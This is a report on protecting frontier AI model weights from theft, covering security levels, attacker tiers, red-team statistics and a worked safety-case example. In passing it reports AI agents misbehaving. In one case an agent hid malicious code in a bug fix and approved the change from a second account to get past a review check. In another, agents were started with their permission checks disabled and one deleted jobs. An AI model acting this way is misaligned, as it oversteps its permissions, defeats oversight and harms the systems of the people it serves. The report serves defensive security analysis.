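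An attacker can also satisfy a control while defeating its purpose. In July 2026, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in ten of the runs an AI agent acted against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, the agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project. It hid the code inside a genuine bug fix and approved the change from a second account it controlled, so a check for a second approval would have passed.

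Some controls also weaken without anyone changing them. Daily Sabah reports that the NSA warned in December 2026 that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to encryption, although officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. A company that encrypts its weights whenever it moves them can still pass a check for encryption after someone has broken the method it uses. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that the NSA also said adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. A state that intercepts an encrypted copy of the weights has in effect stolen them if it can break the encryption before the exposure window closes.

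### Audits and outside reviews

An auditor can test whether the controls on a list work in practice, and might have noticed that a classifier's log had been empty for months. But the general security certificates that companies already hold don't show whether they reach the level of security a safety case requires. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a security programme that broadly follows standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Auditors who certify companies against these standards check how well the companies manage security, but don't try to steal a frontier model as a well-funded gang would.

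Outside reviewers can also check whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. In the February report, Anthropic argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report with access to unpublished Anthropic material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. METR did not review weight security, but its finding is a reason to want a similar review of it.

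Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the trust did not request one for the August report and thinks it should do so next time.

Outsiders can't tell from published documents whether a developer's weight security reaches the required level. In August, Anthropic listed ten controls that protect its weights and redacted caveats about six of them without identifying which six. The redaction is reasonable because a list of weaknesses would help thieves. An auditor bound by confidentiality could read the caveats and publish only a verdict, including which attackers the controls should stop.

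An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may hesitate to fail it. Governments have dealt with this problem in other dangerous industries. RAND studied how regulators get security standards adopted in the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors to find out what would work for AI developers.

### What a failed break-in proves

A company can directly test the safety case's premise that attackers cannot steal the weights by having a team try to steal them. RAND (2024) lists hiring outside teams to do this among its priorities for AI companies. The company learns much less from a failed attempt than from a successful one, which shows that the premise is false for attackers of that strength.

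Suppose a system has withstood $n$ independent attempts. The highest chance of success per attempt that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Failed attempts in a row | Chance of success that the result can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 598 | 0.5% |

One failed attempt rules out almost nothing, and no company will pay for 598 serious ones. Ten attempts by the same team with the same methods also provide less evidence than ten independent attempts.

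Testing each layer separately gives more information for the money than testing them all at once. The testers first try to get past the outermost layer. Whether or not they succeed, the company then starts them just inside it, and so on down to the weights. If 20 attempts fail at each of four layers, the upper limit on the success rate is about 14% for each layer and roughly 0.04% for all four together. Reaching that limit takes 80 attempts instead of several thousand. The combined figure assumes that the layers fail independently. If one administrator's account opens all four, the limit is closer to 14%.

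Testers who have run operations for a state know which routes a state would try, including some that a commercial security firm might not think of. But they can't lawfully bribe an engineer, threaten an engineer's family or tap a telephone network, and they can't use their former employer's secret stock of software flaws. The company has to simulate these attacks by giving the testers an engineer's account, or telling them to assume that a particular program has a flaw and continue from there. In 2024, Anthropic planned to have outside teams simulate insiders and compromised software suppliers.

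Testers also have far less time than a real attacker. According to rud.is, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. An OC4 operation, with 100 people working for a year, has about 1,700 times as much labour. Still, the METR test shows that a short test by one person can be well worth doing.

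### A record without thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public theft of weights as of December 2025. The contractors who misused an Anthropic API key in April 2026 did not reach the weights.

How reassuring it is to find no sign of theft depends on how likely the developer is to notice one. Suppose a developer believes there is a 20% chance that a state has already stolen its weights. If the developer would notice such a theft nine times in ten, finding no sign of one lowers that estimate to about 2%. If it would notice only two times in ten, the estimate drops to about 17%.

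Recent incidents suggest that AI companies can miss a lot that happens on their own systems. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, including the three incidents the company reported in July. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI had a similar problem.

In another case, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't logging that employee's AI use. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents because the jobs had disappeared. Copying the weights leaves the originals in place, so a theft would not be noticed this way.

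A developer can still get useful evidence from its incident history by looking at attacks it caught partway. If the security team finds an intruder at the second layer, the developer learns that the first layer can fail and that the second held at least once. Ten such records are more useful to a safety case than a statement that no theft has occurred.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were "at or just below" SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah and HK01's *英媒：Anthropic及OpenAI系統安全評級低 恐遭中國黑客攻擊*. Daily Sabah adds that neither company immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment.

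Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has researched security at both companies, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3, and that SL3 is well below what is needed against China. Gupta attributes the rating to security reviews, but the coverage doesn't identify the reviewers. It is also unclear whether they compared the companies with a list or tried to steal the weights, which would support very different conclusions.

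Anthropic's own documents support the claim that it doesn't fully meet the definition of SL3. In February, it described its ASL-3 protections as covering "non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders". It still excluded insiders who can get access to the weights, whom SL3 is supposed to stop. Anthropic may stop some of them in practice, but it doesn't claim to.

There is less evidence about OpenAI. Its published frameworks list security practices without naming the outside attackers they should stop, so the claim that it is near SL3 rests mainly on the two unnamed sources and Rosen.

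Some outsiders doubt that Anthropic has met even its own narrower standard. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the standard covers corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic sells access to Claude through the cloud services of all three, so its models run on computers that belong to potential attackers. The strength of this argument depends on how well Anthropic's controls work on rented machines, which outsiders cannot check. When it introduced the protections in May 2025, Anthropic said its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

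Security has probably improved since 2024, when RAND listed seven priorities, including fewer people with access, stronger software interfaces and programmes against insider threats, and found that companies had not widely implemented any of them. Anthropic now requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, and lets only approved devices log in to systems that hold the weights. Its ten published controls don't include confidential computing, another of RAND's priorities, but Anthropic says the list is not complete.

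No public evidence shows that any company has reached SL4, the level that Google and Anthropic recommend for models that automate AI research. According to rud.is, Anthropic wrote in August that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of software flaws. A safety case that must exclude attacks by states therefore can't rely on any security level that a developer is known to have reached.

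### Attackers that Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic's risk reports show how one developer writes about attackers it can't stop. The February report lists three groups that ASL-3 doesn't cover.

- State programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new chains of attacks or by compromising an insider.
- About ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks on unknown software flaws.
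- Sophisticated insiders, and insiders with standing access to systems that process the weights.

This is more informative than "SL3" alone, because a reader can compare it with the list of attackers who could cause the harm. For a model that helps beginners make known weapons, two serious gaps remain. A dishonest engineer could publish the weights, or a state could steal them and then lose control of its copy.

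The figure of about ten groups will also soon be out of date. Anthropic counts only groups with state-level resources. If strong hacking models let an ordinary crime syndicate find and combine unknown flaws, ASL-3 would still be supposed to stop the syndicate, but doing so would be much harder. Anthropic seems to expect this. In August it warned that models improve faster than defences do, and that each new data centre gives attackers another target. It also expects stealing weights to become more attractive as capabilities become harder to extract through its service.

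The February report doesn't claim that the three groups pose no threat. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, could not yet help well-resourced groups with novel weapons. If so, a state would gain little from the weights for that purpose. Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons low, "but with substantial uncertainty", and the risk from known weapons very low but not negligible.

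Anthropic later raised the known-weapons rating, though to no higher than "low", after finding that the vendors' traffic had already been running without classifiers for nine months when Anthropic made the original judgement. The February rating covered risk through the service as well as from theft, so the revision provides little direct evidence about the security of the weights. But a judgement about who could steal the weights also depends on Anthropic's knowledge of its own systems.

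The section on weight security gives no probability of theft for any group, so readers cannot use it in a calculation like the earlier one. Hacking is not among the four kinds of catastrophe Anthropic assesses. thezvi calls the omission odd, and rud.is notes that hacking nonetheless drove more of the changes in the August report than anything else. A state that stole Mythos 5 would gain a leading hacking model, but neither report has a chapter on the harm that could follow.

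### Narrowing the claim

When a developer knows it has fallen short, the simplest response is to claim only what it can support. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it excluded more kinds of insider from the scope of ASL-3. Narrowing the claim makes a document more accurate and lets a government see where help is needed. But it doesn't change the chance that an excluded attacker steals the weights, or what the attacker could then do with them.

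Narrowing the claim to fewer attackers is enough only if the attackers left out could not cause the harm. Otherwise the claim becomes that the model is safe unless a state steals it, and the developer has to add an estimate of how likely that theft is and how bad it would be. A developer unwilling to publish this estimate can still give it to an auditor or regulator.

The developer can also show that the remaining attackers would gain little. When this is true, it is the best response, because it removes those attackers from the list instead of justifying why they remain on it. It works well when the attackers are states and the model only tutors beginners, provided the developer can show that a copy stolen by a state is unlikely to spread.

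But the conclusion has to be reached again for every model, including models the public never sees. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report describes "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which the company intends to use only internally. Its weights are as exposed to theft as those of a commercial model, except that a commercial model needs extra copies to serve customers. An argument made in February about what a state could gain from Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't cover Model 2.

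### Arguing that other developers are no safer

A company may argue that its own weak security adds little risk because a thief who can't get its weights will take a rival's. Anthropic's reports distinguish this marginal risk from absolute risk, defined as the risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and thefts from them are independent. The table shows the chance that at least one model is stolen, and how much of that chance would disappear if one company had perfect security.

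| Chance of theft at each company | Chance that at least one model is stolen | Reduction if one company had perfect security |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 6.6 percentage points |
| 50% | 97% | 3.1 percentage points |

As every company's security gets worse, each company's contribution to the overall risk looks smaller. If each of the five has a 50% chance of theft, each can truthfully report that it adds about three percentage points to the chance of a theft somewhere, even though such a theft is almost certain. A regulator who accepted the marginal argument from all five would approve the combined risk without anyone having defended it.

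Unless the capability is already freely available, a safety case therefore has to include the absolute figure too, because the theft of this company's weights does the same damage whether or not another company's would have been easier to steal.

### Keeping the weights in fewer places

By keeping fewer copies of the weights, a developer can lower the chance of theft without reaching a higher security level. If ten sites hold the weights, and each has an independent 2% chance of losing them during the exposure window, the total chance of theft is 18%. With two sites it is 4%. In the earlier example of the state whose copy might leak, a similar cut in the chance of theft, from 10% to 2%, would lower the added risk from 0.051% to 0.01%.

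This has a commercial cost. Anthropic sells its main models directly and through three cloud companies, partly because customers want them there. Using fewer sites also leaves less computing power to serve customers. A company could restrict only its most dangerous model to one or two well-guarded sites and sell weaker ones everywhere. Anthropic's internal-only model is a partial example, although thezvi can only guess at why the company isn't releasing it.

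Reducing the number of copies helps less against attackers who target people instead of sites. An engineer with access can take the weights whether there are two copies or ten, and a state that has broken into the company's internal network may need only one. The sites also have to be well chosen, since keeping every copy in the weakest data centre would save money and reduce the number of copies without making the most likely theft any harder.

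Hardware could eventually do part of this job. *AI Security Priorities* proposes components that would physically control the weights, so that a model could run without exposing them to the rest of the computer. Such hardware might also let a developer prove to others where its weights are and how it is using them, which would help with the problem of careless rivals. For now it is a research proposal, so a safety case can't rely on it.

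### Delaying training or release

Delaying release gives only limited protection against weight theft, because the weights can be stolen while the model sits on the developer's servers. It does keep them off the extra machines that serve customers, and it gives the security team time to improve defenses. Delaying training is better because there are not yet any weights to steal. If a model is already finished, the developer can get some of the same benefit by deleting it, or by encrypting it, taking it offline and dividing the key among several people.

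A delay has to be long enough for the security work it is meant to allow. RAND estimates that a company starting on SL3 needs six to 12 months. A company that needs SL5 would have to wait until 2028 or 2029 if the Task Force's timetable holds. A shorter delay can still be enough to fix a particular known weakness. In December 2026, a headline on HK01 reported that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by six weeks after finding a way to break strong encryption. Six weeks is far too short to move up a security level, but it might be long enough to replace a vulnerable encryption method.

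Companies resist long delays because rivals may not wait. Under its policy, Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but its firmer promises to delay depend on what competitors do. The case for waiting is strongest for a company that is well ahead, because the delay prevents more harm and the company loses less of its lead. If a rival will publish an equivalent model in four months, a four-month delay removes the need for secrecy but does nothing to stop beginners from getting the capability.

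### Help from governments

Several shortfalls are hard for a company to fix alone. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest approximation of government clearances that is feasible in the private sector, but are unsure it would be enough. They suggest companies might need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. Rosen likewise told the *Financial Times* that the companies need classified threat assessments and specialised expertise from the government.

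The risk from repeated attempts depends on how many operations states will aim at a developer, which companies can only guess. Threat assessments from an intelligence agency would fill this gap in a safety case, because the agency may know whether a foreign service has made a particular AI company a priority. The agency could also lend testers who have carried out real operations, and it might warn the company if an employee has been in contact with a foreign service.

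Voluntary help may not be enough. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do "a lot more" and that the government should require them to. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study that defined SL5, proposes a national effort to reach that level, partly because AI models will make weaker attackers more dangerous too.

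Government help won't arrive in time for a model that already exists, so a developer can't count on it in a current safety case. It also does nothing to protect the weights from the government that provides it, and it may reduce the developer's control over how people use the model. Anthropic already supplies versions of Claude to US national security users on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Every user there has a security clearance and works on an accredited network, which should make the weights much harder to steal than on an ordinary cloud. But Anthropic wrote in February that it did not monitor how those customers used the models. A developer that moved its most dangerous model into such an environment would have a stronger argument that the weights are protected from theft, but it would need a replacement for the monitoring that its argument about misuse depends on.

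## A worked example with one model and three capability claims

Suppose a company finishes training a closed model called Heron on 1 February 2027, tests it for three months and starts selling access on 1 May. The company, the model and all the numbers about them are invented. Tests without safeguards show that Heron can coach people with basic training through making a known biological weapon. It can also find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, and it makes the company's own AI research 1.25 times as fast. The company wants to argue that its filters, monitoring and account checks make Heron safe to sell.

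The company meets SL3 in the demanding sense. Testers with a leading hacking model and a real engineer's account tried to steal the weights and failed. Only 20 people can copy the weights, and each copy needs a second person's approval. This assumption is generous by current standards, given the report that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

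For the first two claims, the company accepts a 1% chance that the weights reach someone who would use them for the harm while the weights still offer something new. The earlier arithmetic allowed a 0.05% risk of catastrophe from theft, which gives the 1% figure if such a person causes a catastrophe one time in 20. If it happens one time in ten, the company can accept only a 0.5% chance.

### Help for novices with known biological weapons

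The company writes the claim as "With Heron, a few people with at most an undergraduate science degree and less than $30,000 could make and release a known pathogen." The $30,000 limit comes from the definition of a novice that Clymer and colleagues use. At the rental price assumed earlier, $30,000 would rent one server for about seven weeks.

To set the exposure window, the company needs to know when people will be able to download an equivalent model. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models, most of which are free to download, about six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of benchmarks. Adding three months of testing before release gives a window of nine and a half months, but the benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps with weapons.

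In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers compared how much Beam and the open-weight Kimi K3 helped people with no science background and at most an undergraduate education plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. They concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The evidence is weak because the sample was small, with one significant outlier, and nobody did any laboratory work, but it suggests that no free equivalent of Heron's coaching existed in November 2026. The company has no measured lag, so it assumes a lag of 18 months for planning.

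| Entry | Novice claim |
|---|---|
| People the model helps | Those with basic training and little money |
| Thieves who pass the three questions | Small groups that want mass deaths |
| Others whom onward transfer adds | Criminals, employees who would publish the weights, states |
| Exposure window | 18 months, to 1 August 2028 |
| Tier to exclude | OC3, and OC4 unless a state's copy is very unlikely to spread |
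| Insiders to name | Lone employees, employees working for criminals or a state, contractors, AI agents with a route to the weights |
| Level held | SL3 |
| Verdict | Depends on onward transfer |

Few of the small groups could beat SL3 themselves, so the risk comes mostly from someone else stealing the weights. The company estimates a 1% chance that criminals steal them during the 18 months. If they do, it estimates a 50% chance that the weights reach someone who would use them to cause harm, since criminals would probably sell or publish them. For states, it estimates a 20% chance of theft over the same period and a 5% chance that a stolen copy then reaches such a person.

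$$1\% \times 50\% + 20\% \times 5\% = 0.5\% + 1\% = 1.5\%$$

This is over the 1% tolerance, so the claim fails. If the chance that the state's copy spreads is 1% instead of 5%, the total is 0.7% and the claim passes, even though the model, thieves and security are unchanged. The table shows how much the other inputs would have to change to have a similar effect.

| Change | Criminals | State | Total |
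|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.5% | 20% × 5% = 1% | 1.5%, fails |
| Chance of spreading cut to 1% | 0.5% | 20% × 1% = 0.2% | 0.7%, passes |
| Chance of spreading cut to 2.5% | 0.5% | 20% × 2.5% = 0.5% | 1%, at the limit |
| Chance of state theft cut to 10% | 0.5% | 10% × 5% = 0.5% | 1%, at the limit |
| Spreading at 1%, state theft raised to 50% | 0.5% | 50% × 1% = 0.5% | 1%, at the limit |

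Stopping criminals altogether would still leave the total at 1%. The last row matters because the 20% chance of theft by states may be too low. The earlier calculation that gave some weight to the pessimists put one OC4 operation's chance of success at 24% even against SL4. If the company could show that a state's copy has only a 1% chance of spreading, it could have underestimated the chance of state theft by a factor of 2.5 and still meet its tolerance.

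So the verdict can depend on onward transfer, the input with the least evidence behind it. By the formula used earlier for failed break-ins, the company would need a record of about 120 stolen models, all of which stayed secret, to show from that record alone, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.5% of stolen models spread. For 1%, it would need about 300. There is no publicly confirmed theft, so the company would need other evidence, such as an intelligence agency's assessment of how the state handles what it steals.

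There are no better estimates for the rest of the sum either. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to turn companies' capability thresholds into expected harm. They produced figures for hacking but found the evidence on biology too thin to support an estimate.

The sum so far leaves out the risk that an employee publishes the weights without outside help. If, as assumed earlier, each of the 20 people with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being willing to do this, the chance that at least two are willing within 18 months is about 0.04%, too small to change the verdict. Without the approval rule, one willing person would be enough, and the chance would rise to about 3%. That alone is three times the tolerance, so for this claim the approval rule reduces the risk more than any defence against states.

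### Strong offensive cyber capability

Heron's hacking ability helps criminals as well as states. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers attacks that used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, concludes that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between individuals and state-sponsored operations. Anthropic sees only attackers who use its own models, but the finding fits the earlier judgement that a syndicate with a leading model should count as OC4 for attacks through software.

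| Entry | Cyber claim |
|---|---|
| People the model helps | Criminals, and states that want more attacks |
| Thieves who pass the three questions | Crime syndicates and states |
| Others whom onward transfer adds | Less capable criminals, if anyone sells or publishes the weights |
| Exposure window | 10 months, to 1 December 2027 |
| Tier to exclude | OC4 |
| Insiders to name | The same as for novices, with more weight on employees a state recruits |
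| Level held | SL3 |
| Verdict | Fails |

The window is ten months, made up of seven months for the lag in hacking, the long end of AISI's estimate, and three months of testing. The company spreads its 18-month theft figures evenly over time, which gives a 0.6% chance that criminals steal the weights within the window and an 11% chance that a state does. Criminals would use the model themselves, so all of the 0.6% counts. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state would either use its copy for a catastrophic attack or let the copy reach someone who would. The state then adds 2.2%, and the total is about 2.8%. To reach 1%, the company would have to cut the chance of theft by a state from 11% to about 2%.

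The input to change here is the window. Suppose an open-weight developer publishes an equally capable model on the day Heron goes on sale, so that the window lasts only three months. Criminals' chance of theft drops to 0.17% and the state's to 3.3%. The total becomes

$$0.17\% + 3.3\% \times 20\% \approx 0.8\%$$

This passes, which would lower the required tier from OC4 to OC3, but only if the theft risk is spread evenly over time. A state that broke in to steal the previous model could take Heron on the first day. If half of the state's 20% comes from intruders who are already inside, its chance of stealing Heron within three months is about 11.7% and the total is 2.5%, so the claim still fails and the tier stays at OC4. A shorter window would lower the tier only if the company had good evidence that no intruders were in its network on 1 February.

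Better safeguards on the service would not help with this. In the illustrative model of Anterola and colleagues, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what an ordinary public service allows to keep the expected damage from an AI model of this kind below $1 billion a year. They stress that these numbers are their own assumptions, and they list weight security among the things an auditor would have to check before believing that a developer had made such a cut.

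### Partial automation of AI research

The chance that the weights reach someone harmful is a poor measure for the third claim. Almost any organisation able to run thousands of copies of Heron would use them for research, and the harm would build up gradually. Anterola and colleagues also drop expected harm for AI research and look at the rate of AI progress instead. The company does something similar and estimates how many months of extra progress a thief would gain:

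$$G = (W - R)(s - 1)$$

Here $W$ is the exposure window in months, $R$ is the time the thief needs to rebuild the tools around the model, and $s$ is how many times faster the model makes research. The company treats a gain of three months as dangerous because that is nearly half the lead that 80,000 Hours estimates for American models. It sets $W$ to the general lag of nine and a half months, rounded up to ten.

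A state-backed laboratory that needs four months to rebuild the tools would gain $(10-4) \times 0.25 = 1.5$ months. The real gain might be smaller, since 80,000 Hours puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's, and running copies of Heron would take processors from the laboratory's other work. A rival company with similar tools might need only one month and would gain 2.25 months. The inputs are rough and 2.25 is close to three, so the rival stays on the list. The company assumes that a rival willing to pay for a theft would spend no more than a crime syndicate, so it classes the rival as an OC3 attacker.

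| Entry | AI research claim |
|---|---|
| People the model helps | Organisations with thousands of processors |
| Thieves who pass the three questions | Rival AI companies; states fall short at this speed |
| Others whom onward transfer adds | Criminals who would sell to a rival; states whose copy might reach one |
| Exposure window | 10 months, to 1 December 2027 |
| Tier to exclude | OC3 |
| Insiders to name | Anyone who can copy the weights, and anyone who could explain the research tools |
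| Level held | SL3 |
| Verdict | Passes, if the tools stay secret too |

Onward transfer doesn't overturn this. With the same chances of spreading as in the novice claim, the probability that the weights would reach a rival is about 0.3% through criminals and about 0.6% through a state, or just under 1% in total.

Now suppose Heron doubles the speed of research, so that $s$ is 2 instead of 1.25. The state-backed laboratory gains six months, nearly the whole American lead. The required tier rises to OC4, or to OC5 if the state makes the theft a top priority, and the claim fails at SL3. The state already gains three months when $s$ is 1.5, so Anthropic's recommendation of roughly SL4 once AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress comes too late on these numbers. A company that measures its own speed-up at between 1.1 and 1.6 should already plan for attacks by states.

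Secrecy about the tools matters nearly as much. If an employee explains them to the state, the rebuilding time could fall from four months to one, which would raise the state's gain to 2.25 months, the same figure that put the rival company on the list. The employee could do this without taking any files, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of this know-how can pass in a brief conversation or through a glance at a screen. The table shows a pass for this claim, but that verdict is therefore the least certain of the three.

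Heron would meet Google's recommendations on all three claims. The company's calculations give the same result for AI research, provided the tools stay secret. They give a different result for hacking because Google assumes defenders will adapt after a theft, and the company hasn't included that in its calculations. If the company believed adaptation would cut the state's chance of causing a catastrophe from 20% to 4%, the cyber total would drop to 1% and the claim would just pass. The company should then include that estimate in the safety case so that a reviewer can challenge it.

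### How each claim should appear in the safety case

The novice claim could read as follows, if the company has evidence that a state's copy is unlikely to spread.

> From 1 February 2027 to 1 August 2028, we put the chance that Heron's weights reach someone who would use them to make a known biological weapon at about 0.7%, below our tolerance of 1%. We exclude operations up to OC3, including employees acting alone or for criminals, contractors, and AI agents with a route to the weights. We do not exclude states, or employees whom a state recruits. We assume a 20% chance that a state steals the weights and a 1% chance that its copy then spreads. This claim fails if the chance of spread is above 2.5%. We will review the claim within a week if a model stolen from any developer turns up in the hands of someone other than the thief.

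Without that evidence, the company should use the 5% figure and report that the claim fails. It should also report that the cyber claim fails.

> We cannot show that Heron's hacking ability is adequately protected from theft. We estimate a chance of about 2.8% that the weights reach someone who would cause a catastrophe with them between 1 February and 1 December 2027, which is above our tolerance of 1%. We rule out theft by operations up to OC3, including the insiders named in the novice claim, but not by state operations at OC4 or OC5 or by employees whom a state recruits. The safeguards on our service do not reduce this risk. We will review the claim when a model that anyone can download first completes the hardest simulated attack that Heron can complete.

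Holding back the release would not fix this failure, but the company could take the weights offline until testers with the resources of an OC4 operation have tried and failed to steal them.

The review trigger needs more detail than the claim can hold. Anterola and colleagues, who propose a similar tripwire for hacking, would fix the number of trials and the amount of text a model may process in advance, because models are more likely to succeed when given more of either. They also point out that two successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. One success is enough to start a review, but the company would need many more trials to show that the downloadable model matches Heron and that the window has closed.

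For AI research, the claim has to include the know-how.

> From 1 February to 1 December 2027, Heron makes our research about 1.25 times as fast. We exclude operations up to OC3, because a rival company could gain more than two months of progress from the weights. We do not exclude states at OC4 or OC5. We estimate that a state-backed laboratory would gain about a month and a half, which we consider tolerable. This estimate assumes that the state does not also learn how our research tools work, and we cannot rule out that an employee will tell it. We will review the claim when our measured speed-up reaches 1.4.

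The company sets the trigger at 1.4 because it needs time to act before the speed-up reaches 1.5, where states join the list.

A badly written version might cover all three claims at once.

> Heron has SL3 security, in line with industry best practice. We consider theft by malicious actors unlikely, so the model is safe to deploy.

Nobody could check this statement, because the company doesn't specify which meaning of "SL3" it intends or who the "malicious actors" are, and "unlikely" could mean the 1% chance for criminals or the 20% chance for states. The statement has no end date, and no event would oblige the company to review it. It also gives one answer for all three capabilities, even though their results differed under the same security.

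Naming the attackers' motives and abilities doesn't fix the problem if the company considers each attacker separately. The statement in Clymer and colleagues' example that no outsider is both motivated and able to remove the safeguards could be true for Heron's novice claim. The state can steal the weights but doesn't want to start an epidemic, and the extremist group wants to start one but can't steal the weights. The state's copy would still account for two-thirds of the 1.5%.
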